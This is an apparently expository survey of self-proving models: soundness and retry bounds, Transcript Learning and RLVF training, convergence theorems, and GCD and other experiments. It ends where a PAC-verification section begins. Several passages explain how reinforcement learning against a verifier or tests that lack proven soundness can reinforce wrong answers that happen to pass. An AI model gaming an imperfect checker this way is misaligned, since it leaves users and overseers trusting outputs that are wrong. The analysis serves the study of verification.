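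With $\beta$ still at 0.4 but $s = 2^{-20}$, at most about one accepted answer in 420,000 is wrong. The verifier may reject 60% of the model's answers, but Bob can rely on the ones it accepts because $s$ is far smaller than $\beta$. With the Bézout verifier, an accepted answer is never wrong, even if the model almost never produces a valid proof.

When $s$ is positive, the bound $s/\beta$ applies to an accepted answer drawn at random, and it may fail for a particular question. If the model always gets Bob's question wrong, any answer the verifier accepts is wrong, but the verifier accepts with probability at most $s$. The value of $\beta$ in the bound must also be the one for the distribution that the questions come from. If Verifiability drops to 0.001 on unfamiliar inputs, the bound for $s = 2^{-20}$ rises to about 0.1%.

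### The cost of trying again

If the verifier rejects an answer, Amit and colleagues advise the user to have the model generate another, or to find a better model. Generating another is safe with the Bézout verifier. If $s$ is positive, though, each attempt gives a wrong answer a new chance to pass. On a question that the model always gets wrong, the probability that the verifier accepts at least once in $k$ attempts can be as high as

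$$1 - (1-s)^k \;\le\; ks .$$

Suppose that $s = 1\%$, and that a model always answers and proves half of all questions correctly but always gets the other half wrong. If the verifier accepts wrong answers as often as $s$ allows, then with one attempt per question, about 1% of accepted answers are wrong. With up to 100 attempts per question, the verifier accepts a wrong answer on 63% of the questions the model gets wrong, and 39% of all accepted answers are wrong. Retrying adds no correct answers, because on the first attempt the model already proves every answer it can get right.

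The remedy is to choose the maximum number of attempts, $k$, beforehand and use a verifier whose error, $s$, is small compared with $1/k$. With $s = 2^{-20}$, a hundred attempts on one question have a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a false acceptance.

Programmers run into the same problem when they sample programs from a language model until one passes a set of tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this on two coding benchmarks whose tests miss some errors. Sampling more programs can't make a passing program more likely to be right, so more computing power can't raise the method's accuracy past a ceiling. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10. Running the same tests again doesn't help, because a wrong program that passes them once will pass them every time.

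### The cost of a smaller soundness error

As in the graph protocol, a verifier that uses randomness can lower its error from $s$ to $s^m$ by running the protocol $m$ times and accepting only if every run succeeds. A trained model, unlike the honest prover, may fail some of these runs.

Suppose a model has the right answer but convinces the verifier in only 95% of runs, and the soundness error $s$ is 1/3 per run. Requiring the model to pass ten runs reduces the soundness error to 1 in 59,049, but if its failures are independent, it passes all ten only about 60% of the time. The loss is smaller if the failures are concentrated on certain inputs. A model that always fails on the same 5% of inputs and never on the others still passes on 95% of inputs, however often the verifier repeats the protocol.

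The verifier can also tolerate a few failures. If it runs the protocol 20 times and accepts when at least 17 runs succeed, the model with independent failures passes 98% of the time, and a wrong answer passes at most about once in 350,000. Both figures are better than with ten runs and no tolerance, but the verifier has to run the protocol twice as many times.

When a person does the checking, their mistakes add to the model's. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses a review in which a claim is rejected if it fails a single check. If the model answers each challenge adequately with probability 99% and the person does each check correctly with probability 98%, a true claim is guaranteed only a 74% chance of surviving ten checks. The person's mistakes can also let a false claim through, so each passed check provides less evidence and the review needs more checks.

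Calculations like these require a known bound on $s$, which is usually unavailable when the verifier is itself a trained model. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a language model working near the limit of its competence may reject good arguments and accept flawed ones. Training a verifier to be perfectly sound may be infeasible, because the number of examples required can grow in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, *Verify to Amplify*, 2026).

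### Approximate answers and questions with several right answers

A GCD is either right or wrong, but for some questions a close answer is good enough. Amit and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to a given number below one billion. To allow for close answers, they replace the condition $y = F^*(x)$ with a loss $\ell(x, y)$ between 0 and 1. For answers up to one billion, the loss can be the distance from the true count divided by $10^9$. The user then chooses a threshold $\lambda$, which is $10^{-6}$ if an error of 1,000 is acceptable.

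The two conditions on the verifier are now that the honest prover always convinces it of an answer with loss 0, and that no prover can convince it of an answer with loss above $\lambda$ with probability greater than $s$. Neither condition covers a count that is off by 500, so the verifier may accept or reject it. This gives the verifier's designer some freedom, because the verifier never has to distinguish an exact count from one that is slightly off. The earlier bounds still hold, with "wrong" now meaning a loss above $\lambda$, so a $\beta$-self-proving model gives an answer within the threshold with probability at least $\beta - s$.

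If the loss is the fraction of symbols in $y$ that must change to make it correct, the result is an *interactive proof of proximity*. Researchers originally studied such proofs for a different purpose, to let a verifier decide after reading only a small part of its input.

The same definition covers questions with several right answers. The ground truth is a set of acceptable pairs $(x, y)$, and the loss is 0 for exactly those pairs. For example, the task might be to find integers $z_0$ and $z_1$ with $212z_0 + 159z_1 = 53$. Both $(1, -1)$ and $(4, -5)$ are right, as are infinitely many others, and the verifier must accept any of them from an honest prover.

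Some questions have no right answer, such as the same question with 1 in place of 53. The verifier should reject every pair of integers a model offers, so such questions lower the Verifiability of even a perfect model. If they make up 10% of the inputs, $\beta$ can't exceed $0.9 + 0.1s$. To give the model credit for recognising them, the designer must add "no solution" to the possible outputs and find a way to prove it. For this question, the number 53 is enough proof, because it divides both 212 and 159 but not 1.

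## How is a model trained to produce proofs?

A neural network is trained in many small steps. At each step, the training program measures how well the model does, computes how that measure would change if each parameter moved slightly (the *gradient*), and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve it. For a self-proving model, the natural measure is Verifiability. But the verifier is an ordinary program that outputs a single bit, accept or reject, which can't be differentiated. When it rejects the proof $(1, -2)$ for the GCD of 212 and 159, the verdict doesn't show that the second number is off by one. In a protocol with many rounds, the verdict comes only at the end.

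The model's own probabilities do have gradients. A language model writes one token at a time (a token may be a word fragment or, in the GCD task, a digit, a sign or a delimiter), and the probability of each possible next token changes smoothly with the parameters $\theta$. Amit and colleagues propose two training methods that use only these gradients. In both, the training program has the verifier's code and can run it as often as needed, which is far cheaper than asking people to rate answers.

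### Transcript Learning

The simpler method is to imitate transcripts that the verifier has already accepted. Suppose there is a source of such transcripts. For an input $x$, it supplies $\pi^* = (y^*, q_1^*, a_1^*, \dots, q_R^*, a_R^*)$, which contains the output, the verifier's questions and a prover's answers over $R$ rounds. *Transcript Learning* repeats the following steps:

1. Draw an input $x$ from $\mu$ and an accepted transcript $\pi^*$ for it.
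2. For each token $s$ that the prover wrote, compute $\alpha_s(\theta)$, the probability that the model would write the same token after $x$ and the transcript so far. The verifier's questions are part of the context, but the model doesn't learn to write them.
3. Compute the gradient $d_s = \nabla_\theta \log \alpha_s(\theta)$ for each of these tokens.
4. Change the parameters to
$$\theta + \lambda \cdot \prod_s \alpha_s(\theta) \cdot \sum_s d_s ,$$
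where the *learning rate* $\lambda$ sets the size of the step.

After $N$ rounds of this, the method outputs the average of all the parameter vectors it has passed through.

These steps increase the *agreement* $A(\theta)$. This is the probability that the model, asked the same questions, writes exactly what the prover wrote:

$$A(\theta) = \Pr_{x,\,\pi^*,\,\pi}\,[\,\pi = \pi^*\,] .$$

When the two transcripts agree, the verifier accepts the model's transcript. Therefore $A(\theta) \le \mathrm{ver}(\theta)$, and training that increases agreement also raises a lower bound on Verifiability.

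To derive the gradient of $A$, fix $x$ and $\pi^*$. The model writes the whole transcript with probability $p = \prod_s \alpha_s$, because it generates one token after another. For any positive function, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. So

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \prod_s \alpha_s(\theta) \cdot \sum_s d_s .$$

The average of the left side over $x$ and $\pi^*$ is $\nabla A(\theta)$, so each update moves the parameters, on average, in the direction that increases the agreement fastest.

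Agreement can be much lower than Verifiability when there are several valid proofs. Suppose the source picks one of ten valid pairs of Bézout coefficients at random for each input. A model that does the same always convinces the verifier but agrees with the source only 10% of the time, and no model can agree more often. The method therefore suits a source that gives nearly the same proof every time, like the extended Euclidean algorithm.

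### Why the product matters

Ordinary next-token training of language models uses the sum $\sum_s d_s$ without the product. It follows the gradient of $\log p$ instead of $p$, so it weights every transcript equally, whereas Transcript Learning gives most weight to the transcripts that the model can already nearly reproduce.

The product is tiny when the transcript is long or the model is untrained. In Amit and colleagues' number format, the answer 53 and its proof $(1, -1)$ take nine tokens, including signs and delimiters. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, the product is 39%. If it gives each of the roughly 210 possible tokens equal probability, the product is about $10^{-21}$, and the update has almost no effect.

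A toy model with one parameter shows how much this can slow training. Suppose the model writes the only valid transcript with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and $p$ starts at one in a million. With $\lambda = 1$, next-token training changes $\theta$ by $1-p$ at each step and reaches $p = 1/2$ after about 15 steps. Transcript Learning changes $\theta$ by $p(1-p)$ at each step and takes about a million steps to reach the same point.

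Next-token training also gives a lower bound on Verifiability. By Jensen's inequality,

$$e^{\,\mathbb{E}[\log p]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[p] \;=\; A(\theta) \;\le\; \mathrm{ver}(\theta) .$$

For example, if $-\log p$ averages 0.05 over transcripts, the Verifiability is at least $e^{-0.05}$, or about 95%. So there is little reason to keep the product when training a model from scratch.

### Where do accepted transcripts come from?

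If the honest prover is efficient, one can run it on random inputs and record its conversations with the verifier. Efficient honest provers exist for a wide range of computations. The transcripts can also come from any other prover, as long as the verifier accepted them, and one can collect them all before training.

When a proof is hard to find, one may still be able to start with the solution and construct a problem to fit it. Amit and colleagues give an example from cryptography. Setting up a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a public line, requires a large prime $p$ and the prime factors of $p-1$. The verifier can easily check the factors by multiplying them and testing each for primality. Finding them requires factoring a large number, and no fast method is known for doing this on ordinary computers.

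The generator can easily obtain the factors by choosing them first, then multiplying them and adding 1 to get a candidate input. Multiplying 2, 3, 5 and 7 gives 210, and 211 is prime, so the input 211 and the proof $(2,3,5,7)$ make a training example. Multiplying 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 gives 30,030, but 30,031 is 59 × 509, so the generator tries again.

However, the constructed problems may differ from the ones users ask about. For most large primes $p$, $p - 1$ has a large prime factor, but a generator that multiplies small primes never produces such a $p$. A model trained on its examples might learn only to try small primes. A simple method that Adam Kalai published in 2003 fixes this by drawing uniformly random integers along with their factors. Keeping only the integers $n$ for which $n + 1$ is prime gives uniformly random primes $p = n + 1$, with the factors of $p - 1$ already known.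 For 1,024-bit numbers, about one even integer in 355 passes this test. Most tasks have no such exact remedy, so Amit and colleagues recommend using varied generators and testing the model on inputs from other sources.

### Annotated transcripts

Designers of proof systems keep the prover's messages as short as possible. Short messages can be hard to learn, because the model must produce the result of a long computation without writing down the steps. For example, the proof that the GCD of 46 and 39 is 1 consists of the coefficients $(-11, 13)$, which are hard to see from the inputs alone.

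An *annotated transcript* includes some of the working. For the GCD, it contains the first $T$ steps of the extended Euclidean algorithm, which writes smaller and smaller remainders as combinations of the two inputs:

$$7 = 46 - 39, \qquad 4 = -5\cdot 46 + 6\cdot 39, \qquad 3 = 6 \cdot 46 - 7 \cdot 39, \qquad 1 = -11\cdot 46 + 13\cdot 39 .$$

An *annotator* adds this working to the training transcripts. The trained model writes the working and then the proof, and a simple program called an *extractor* sends only the proof to the verifier. The model keeps the full text as context for later rounds. Writing the working first is the same idea as chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer.

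Annotation can't weaken soundness, because the verifier never sees the model's intermediate steps. The model may make a mistake in a step and still send a valid proof, and plausible steps don't help a wrong answer pass. In Amit and colleagues' GCD experiments, annotation raised Verifiability more than any other change to the training.

### Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback

Sometimes there is no source of accepted transcripts, or the model has already learned what it can from them. It can then generate its own. *Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* (RLVF) works as follows:

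1. Draw an input $x$ from $\mu$, and let the model generate an output $y$.
2. Run the verifier's code to produce each question, and let the model answer it.
3. If the verifier accepts, change the parameters to $\theta + \lambda \sum_s d_s$, where the sum covers all the tokens that the model wrote. If it rejects, leave them unchanged.

The update has no product of probabilities. In Transcript Learning, the source supplies transcripts at a rate that doesn't depend on the model, so the update must include the factor $p$ explicitly. In RLVF, the model itself writes each transcript with probability $p$, so the factor is already there in how often the transcript occurs. To see this, write Verifiability as a sum over accepted transcripts and apply $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ again:

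$$\nabla\,\mathrm{ver}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{\pi \text{ accepted}} \nabla \Pr_\theta[\pi \mid x] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}[V \text{ accepts}] \cdot \sum_s d_s\Big].$$

Given the earlier messages, the verifier's random choices don't depend on $\theta$, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. RLVF therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of Verifiability itself, not of a lower bound. It rewards every valid proof, including ones the honest prover would never send.

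However, RLVF cannot train a model that never convinces the verifier. A model with a Verifiability of one in a million needs about a million attempts to get one update. Amit and colleagues therefore suggest training on transcripts until the model succeeds at a reasonable rate, then switching to RLVF. Rejected attempts require less computation than accepted ones because the program can skip computing their gradients.

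If each input has exactly one acceptable transcript, agreement equals Verifiability, and RLVF and Transcript Learning have the same expected update. RLVF makes large updates rarely, while Transcript Learning makes tiny updates constantly. On such a task, next-token training is the better way to start training an untrained model.

A verifier with a positive soundness error $s$ will sometimes accept a wrong answer, and RLVF then reinforces that answer. Over time, the model may come to prefer the wrong answers that pass most often. Soundness keeps the probability of accepting a wrong answer to at most $s$, even if the prover has trained against the verifier for months. There is no such guarantee if nobody has proved the verifier sound. Paradise notes that verifiers usually lack a soundness proof in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the version of the method that developers apply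 to large language models.

### How many transcripts are enough?

Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning works under certain conditions. Their theorem involves three quantities:

- $C$ is the largest number of tokens in a proof.
- $B_{\mathrm{Lip}}$ limits how fast the log-probability of any token can change as the parameters move.
- $B_{\mathrm{Norm}}$ is a distance from the starting point, $\theta = 0$, within which there are parameters $\theta^*$ with agreement at least $1 - \varepsilon/2$.

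If $A(\theta)$ is also concave, meaning that its graph never lies below a straight line between two of its points, then training on

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{4\,C^2\,B_{\mathrm{Norm}}^2\,B_{\mathrm{Lip}}^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

transcripts gives a model whose expected Verifiability is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

With $C = 20$, $B_{\mathrm{Norm}} = 10$, $B_{\mathrm{Lip}} = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives $4 \cdot 400 \cdot 100 / 0.01$, or 16 million transcripts. The analysis treats the method as standard stochastic gradient ascent. No update direction is longer than $C B_{\mathrm{Lip}} = 20$, so a textbook theorem puts the expected agreement within $B_{\mathrm{Norm}} \cdot 20/\sqrt{N} = 200/4{,}000 = 0.05$ of the agreement at $\theta^*$. The agreement at $\theta^*$ is at least 0.95, so the expected agreement is at least 0.90. Halving $\varepsilon$ or doubling the length of the proof quadruples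 the number of transcripts.

The full statement requires $A$ to be concave for all parameter vectors in $\mathbb{R}^d$. Taken literally, this leaves nothing to learn. Suppose $A(a) < A(b)$ for two parameter vectors. Moving from $b$ to $a$ and then on in the same direction, a concave function must keep falling at least as steeply:

$$A\big(a + t(a-b)\big) \;\le\; A(a) - t\,\big(A(b) - A(a)\big).$$

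For large $t$ the right side is negative, which is impossible because $A$ is a probability. So a concave $A$ on all of $\mathbb{R}^d$ must be constant, and if some model has 95% agreement, the untrained one does too.

The natural fix is to require concavity only within distance $B_{\mathrm{Norm}}$ of the starting point. But the parameters must then stay in that region, and nothing in the algorithm keeps them there. In the example, each step can have length 0.0025, so 16 million steps could cover a distance of 40,000, while the region has radius 10. The standard solution is to move the parameters back to the nearest point of the region whenever they leave it. The same bound on $N$ then holds.

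The repaired theorem still doesn't describe training from scratch. The gradient of $A$ has length at most $C B_{\mathrm{Lip}} A(\theta)$, because the product of probabilities multiplies every update. If $A$ is concave between 0 and $\theta^*$, it can't rise by more than its initial slope times the distance, so

$$A(\theta^*) \;\le\; A(0) + C\,B_{\mathrm{Lip}}\,B_{\mathrm{Norm}}\,A(0) .$$

With the numbers above, $A(0)$ is therefore at least $0.95/201$, or about 0.5%. A model that chose each of 20 tokens uniformly from 210 would have an agreement below $10^{-46}$. The assumptions can all hold only if the model already reproduces some of the transcripts before this training starts, for example if $\theta$ measures the change from a pretrained model.

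Amit and colleagues acknowledge that concavity generally fails for neural networks and offer the theorem to build intuition. The theorem suggests keeping proofs short, which is reasonable for the verifier but can be misleading about training. In base 10, the GCD and proof for 46 and 39 take 11 tokens, and three steps of annotation increase this to 40. The bound on the number of transcripts then becomes 13 times as large, but in the experiments, training with annotations reached a higher Verifiability in the same number of iterations.

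### Convergence results from 2026

Working with $\log p$ removes the difficulty with concavity, because $\log p$ can fall without limit. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study models in which only the final, linear layer is trained, and for these $\log p$ is concave in the parameters. They assume that each input has one correct response of $N$ tokens and that some weight vector of length 1 scores each correct next token above every alternative by a margin of at least $\gamma$.

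Under these conditions, next-token training with a suitable learning rate needs about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For $\gamma = \varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 1,000 examples. Here $B_{\mathrm{Norm}}$ is roughly $1/\gamma$, so Amit and colleagues' formula would give about $C^2/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$. The newer bound removes the factor $C^2$ and one factor of $1/\varepsilon$.

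Amit and colleagues prove no convergence theorem for RLVF, and Paradise still listed the theory as unfinished in March 2026. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove one for their linear models. They use the RLVF update but mostly draw the attempts from a fixed *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning. About $1/(\alpha\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ attempts are enough on inputs for which the base model gives the correct response with probability at least $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 1\%$ and the same $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, that is 100,000. If the program may try each input repeatedly, it needs only about $(1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ verdicts, or 11,000. Their analysis gives similar but slower convergence when the current model generates all the attempts, as in RLVF itself.

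Training can require far more verdicts for inputs on which the base model does no better than guessing. With $k$ possible tokens and a response of $N$ tokens, the number can grow like $k^N$, which for nine tokens from a vocabulary of 210 is about $8 \times 10^{20}$. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm that sees only final verdicts can do substantially better. If the algorithm is told after each token whether the response is correct so far, the factor $k^N$ falls to $Nk$, or 1,890, but a verifier in an interactive proof doesn't give this feedback. The lower bound applies only to the worst case, however, and in Amit and colleagues' GCD experiment RLVF substantially improved a model that had first learned from transcripts.

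Even a model that often succeeds can get stuck. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, give a small example. The input is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The verifier accepts "1, 1" after either input, but accepts "2, 2" only after the input 1. If the model writes each digit as a 1 with probability $p$, regardless of the input, its Verifiability is

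$$p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2 ,$$

which is lowest at $p = 1/3$. From any starting point above 1/3, training leads to $p = 1$ and perfect Verifiability. From below 1/3 it leads to $p = 0$, where the model always writes "2, 2" and fails on half of all inputs. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer in this example, so soundness does nothing to prevent it.

Barzilai and colleagues also identify a condition under which training on accepted outputs succeeds. They model reasoning as a chain of $S$ steps, where the model chooses among skills it already has at each step. If the right choice at every step raises the probability of acceptance by at least a fixed factor, and every wrong choice lowers it, the number of training steps grows only as $S^2$, up to a logarithmic factor.

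The smaller the advantage, the longer training takes, as parity problems show. Suppose the task is to determine whether the number of ones in certain positions of a 20-bit string is odd, and the model must discover which positions count. Any wrong set of positions gives the right answer half the time, so choosing correctly whether to include one position helps only if the other 19 choices are also right. For a model that starts by choosing at random, each right choice raises the chance of acceptance by a factor of only $1 + 2^{-19}$. Annotated transcripts avoid this difficulty because they show the right choice at each step.

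All these methods train a model for one verifier at a time, so a new task requires new training. Paradise lists two open problems. One is whether one model could take any verifier from some broad class as part of its input and prove its answers to that verifier. The other is whether some property of a proof system, analogous to the VC dimension of a hypothesis class, determines how much data a model needs to learn to prove its answers.

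### Learning the verifier too

Many tasks have no verifier that a programmer could write down, such as checking a mathematical argument in ordinary English. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ask how many examples it takes to learn one. Each example is a problem with a step-by-step solution and a label that marks the first faulty step, if there is one. If a class of $|H|$ candidate verifiers contains a perfect one, then

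$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

examples are enough to find a verifier with error at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a million candidates and $\varepsilon = \delta = 5\%$, that is about 340 examples.

This verifier would be poorly suited to RLVF. Its error rate is an average over solutions like those in its training data, and RLVF changes the model until its solutions pass, which may make them very different from that data. Balcan and colleagues therefore also define a stronger goal, a verifier that accepts no faulty solution on most problems, wherever the solution came from. The number of training problems again grows only with $\ln|H|$, but each problem must come with a complete list of the solutions that count as correct, and the set of possible reasoning steps must be finite. The guarantee is close to soundness, except that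 it covers most problems, not all.

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan et al., 2026) lets the verifier learn while it is in use. An expert corrects its mistakes on solutions that the model writes in response to its verdicts. A verifier that judges single steps well can then make a weak model much more reliable. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 20%. It writes a correct solution about once in ten million attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the model retries each rejected step, it needs only about 50 attempted steps.

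Balcan and colleagues compare live correction with training on recordings of the expert checking the model's work, which resembles Transcript Learning with the verifier as the student. For the same amount of data, the rate of accepted errors can be higher with recordings than with live correction, by a factor proportional to the VC dimension of the class of verifiers. In the example they construct, the learned verifier wrongly rejects a correct step, and the model responds with a kind of faulty step that almost never appears in the recordings.

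## What did the greatest-common-divisor experiments show?

The GCD task predates self-proving models. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained transformers on pairs of integers below one million and found that accuracy depended heavily on the base used to write the numbers. It was 84.7% in base 10, 61.8% in base 11 and 96.8% in base 420. Model size hardly mattered. In base 30, accuracy was 93.3% with fewer than 300,000 parameters and 93.4% with 714 million.

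Accuracy overstates how well a model computes GCDs, because two large random integers have a GCD of 1 about 61% of the time. A model that always answers 1 therefore does about as well as Charton's base-11 model, which reliably recognised only two of the GCDs up to 100. A model that must also send Bézout coefficients gets no credit for answering 1 without a valid pair.

Following Charton's most successful choices, Amit and colleagues drew integers between 1 and 10,000 log-uniformly, so that numbers from 10 to 100 come up about as often as numbers from 1,000 to 10,000, and wrote them in base 210, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7. They trained a GPT-style transformer with eight layers and 6.3 million parameters from scratch, using only GCD sequences. Transcript Learning ran for 100,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each, or about 100 million sequences, drawn from a fixed set of about 10 million. Elsewhere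 they put the set at about one million. They tested each model on 1,000 held-out pairs.

| Training | Correctness | Verifiability | 95% margin for Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable | |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | ± 3.0 points |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% | ± 2.6 points |
| Transcript Learning with annotations | 98.6% | 96.0% | ± 1.2 points |

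The margins of error come from the usual formula for a proportion $p$ in 1,000 trials, $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/1000}$. The three Verifiability scores differ by much more than these margins. But the formula accounts only for the choice of test pairs, and retraining from a different random start could also change the scores.

Learning to prove may have slightly reduced accuracy. The model trained only on answers made 2 mistakes in 1,000, and the one trained on annotated transcripts made 14. If the two were equally accurate, a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time. It could still come from ordinary differences between training runs.

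The Bézout verifier never accepts a wrong GCD, so all 603 answers it accepted from the second model were right. It rejected the other 397, but only about 12 of the model's 1,000 answers were wrong, so about 385 of the rejected answers (97%) were also right. A user of this model would learn almost nothing from a rejection. With annotations, the verifier rejected only 40 answers, and about 14 of those were wrong.

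### How much did reinforcement learning help?

RLVF raised Verifiability and left correctness almost unchanged, so the model mostly learned to prove answers it already got right. The size of the improvement is unclear because Amit and colleagues give inconsistent figures. The table of results implies a rise from 60.3% to 78.3%, the text gives 40% to 79.3%, and the caption to the learning curve gives a starting point of 48%.

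The two final scores agree to within sampling error, but the starting scores, 40% and 48%, do not. If the same model were tested twice on 1,000 pairs each, a gap that large would appear less than once in a thousand times. Amit and colleagues mention only one RLVF run, so the gain could be anything from 18 to 39 points.

The gain also took a lot of computing time. The run took four million iterations and lasted one month and four days on one graphics processor (an NVIDIA A10G), while a run of Transcript Learning with annotations took about 75 minutes. At the stated batch size of 2,048, the model made about 8 billion attempts, an average of about 80 for each of the 100 million ordered pairs of integers up to 10,000. It still left more than a fifth of its answers unproved.

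This comparison between the two methods isn't quite fair. The RLVF run started from a model that had not been trained on annotations, and Amit and colleagues report no run that started from the annotated model. Training the annotated model also required running the extended Euclidean algorithm on millions of pairs to produce the annotations, which RLVF doesn't need.

### Steps that the models never saw

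To measure the effect of annotations, Amit and colleagues varied the number of Euclidean steps, $T$, in the training transcripts and trained three models for each value. Models trained with more steps had higher Verifiability.

The model writes the GCD first, then the working, then the coefficients, so annotations could help with the proof but not with the answer. This probably explains why they did not improve correctness.

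Every model succeeded more often than it could have by only carrying out Euclid's algorithm on the page, which would fail whenever the algorithm needs more than $T$ steps. Amit and colleagues estimated this limit by measuring how often the algorithm finishes within $T$ steps on 100,000 random pairs. For 46 and 39, for example, the algorithm takes five steps. With $T = 3$, the working contains the numbers 46, 39 and 7, along with some quotients and coefficients, and the model must go straight from there to the proof $(-11, 13)$ without writing down the remainders 4, 3 and 1.

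The network does some of the calculation internally, since the model trained without annotations wrote no steps and still proved 60% of its answers. It is harder to say whether the models learned a general method, because the test pairs came from the same small range as the training pairs. Log-uniform sampling often repeats small numbers, so about three quarters of newly drawn pairs would already be among 10 million training draws. If the held-out test excludes those pairs, it consists mostly of larger numbers than this sampling usually produces, and if it includes them, it largely measures performance on pairs from the training set. A test on integers above 10,000 would have been more informative, but Amit and colleagues report none.

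### Does the base matter for proofs too?

A number's last digit shows which prime factors of the base divide the number. Those factors are 2 and 5 in base 10, and 2, 3, 5 and 7 in base 210. This helps explain why Charton's models did well in bases such as 30 and 420 and badly in large prime bases.

Amit and colleagues tested whether Verifiability also depends on the number of distinct prime factors in the base. They trained a model in each of 68 bases between 2 and 1,386, with 17 bases for each number of distinct prime factors from one to four. Bases with more prime factors gave higher Verifiability, and the error bars did not overlap, but the differences were only a few percentage points. They attribute the small differences to shorter training, since these runs used about a tenth as many samples as the others.

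The size of the base may also have mattered. The smallest base with four different prime factors is 210, so every number written in those bases had at most two digits. A base with one prime factor can be as small as 2, where 10,000 has 14 digits.

### What the GCD task leaves out

The experiment shows that a small transformer can learn to produce valid proofs for most of its answers, and that training it only on correct answers and accepted proofs may not be enough. But the experiment tests an unusually easy case of the theory.

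Because the proof is a single message, the model never had to answer an unexpected question or keep its answers consistent over several rounds.

The verifier also doesn't need the model, because Euclid's algorithm takes at most 19 divisions for integers up to 10,000. The transformer can do only this task and performs roughly 12 million arithmetic operations for every token it generates, so running it takes far more computation than running the honest prover.

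### Other tasks and longer conversations

No independent group appears to have repeated the GCD experiment. Zhao and Kang's notes on Paradise's March 2026 lecture list it under the heading "Ancient Experiments", with no newer runs alongside it. Researchers have trained or tested provers on other tasks, and each study covers part of what the GCD task leaves out.

For some tasks a proof is expensive to find and cheap to check. One way to prove that a polynomial is never negative is to write it as a sum of squares, as in

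$$2x^2 - 2xy + y^2 = x^2 + (x-y)^2 .$$

Anyone can check this by multiplying out the right side, but finding the squares for a large polynomial can take a lot of computation. Pelleriti, Spiegel and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Sum-of-Squares*, trained a transformer on more than 100 million polynomials to predict which terms the squares need. This leaves a conventional solver with a much smaller problem, and a fallback procedure takes over if the prediction is inadequate. The network doesn't write the proof itself, so its mistakes waste time without making a false claim pass. This seems a more promising use of a learned prover than computing GCDs, because the network saves work that somebody would otherwise have to do.

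Senthilkumar (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, studied Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, using a verifier that makes no mistakes. The model had to find a minimal sufficient reason for a decision, which is a set of facts that settles the decision and contains none that could be dropped. Senthilkumar trained it either on the steps of a simple deletion algorithm or on correct solutions by the much larger models Claude Opus and Sonnet. Training on the algorithm's steps worked better, which fits the success of Euclidean annotations, but the advantage held only for the type of decision the model had trained on. Reinforcement learning changed the model's strategy without improving its accuracy, even though the reward came from an exact check. The model gave too many facts or too few, depending on how Senthilkumar weighted the reward.

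In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained the prover and the verifier together to converse over several rounds. One task was to decide whether two graphs with about ten points each are isomorphic. The verifier can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for a matching point in the other. After training on a set of 10,000 graphs, verifiers classified new pairs almost perfectly with the prover's help. The help mattered most to verifiers too weak to solve the problem alone.

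Hammond and Adam-Day's second task was to tell correct Python programs from ones with a small bug. GPT-4o was the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. The best protocols improved the verifier's accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained without a prover. Part of that advantage may have come from a weak baseline, because a change in the training method also made the verifier trained alone much more accurate. A learned verifier also has no proven bound on its soundness error. Hammond and Adam-Day could only sample ten conversations per program and count how often the verifier was wrong in all of them, which does not bound its error with a new prover.

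The benchmark by Shu and colleagues has fixed verifiers with proven soundness, and some of its protocols run for hundreds of rounds. In one of them, the *sum-check protocol*, the prover claims a value for the sum of a polynomial over all inputs of zeros and ones. The verifier replies to each message with a fresh random number, which the prover must use in its next message. The models had one ten-minute attempt at each case. GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 21 of the 40 multi-round cases, while Claude 5 Opus passed 18 in a single run and Kimi K3 only 3. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 12 with its developer's own agent software and 7 with OpenAI's Codex, so the software around a model can matter a good deal.

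These models had no special training as provers, and they relied heavily on programs they wrote during the test. In 18 of the one-message cases, Shu and colleagues removed every tool except the connection to the verifier. The number of cases passed fell from 12 to 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 10 to 2 for GPT-5.6 Terra. A model with a programming tool has little need to learn Bézout coefficients the way the small transformer did, since it can write Euclid's algorithm in a few lines and send the verifier the result.

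Nobody seems to have published the most direct test of the theory, which would be to train a model on accepted transcripts or verdicts until it can answer a provably sound verifier's random challenges over many rounds.

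## Can a trained classifier be verified with less data than training takes?

The buyer of the $1,000,000 model wants evidence that it is close to the best of its type. Goldwasser and colleagues made this goal precise with PAC verification, which they presented in 2021 at ITCS, a theoretical computer science conference.

### The definition

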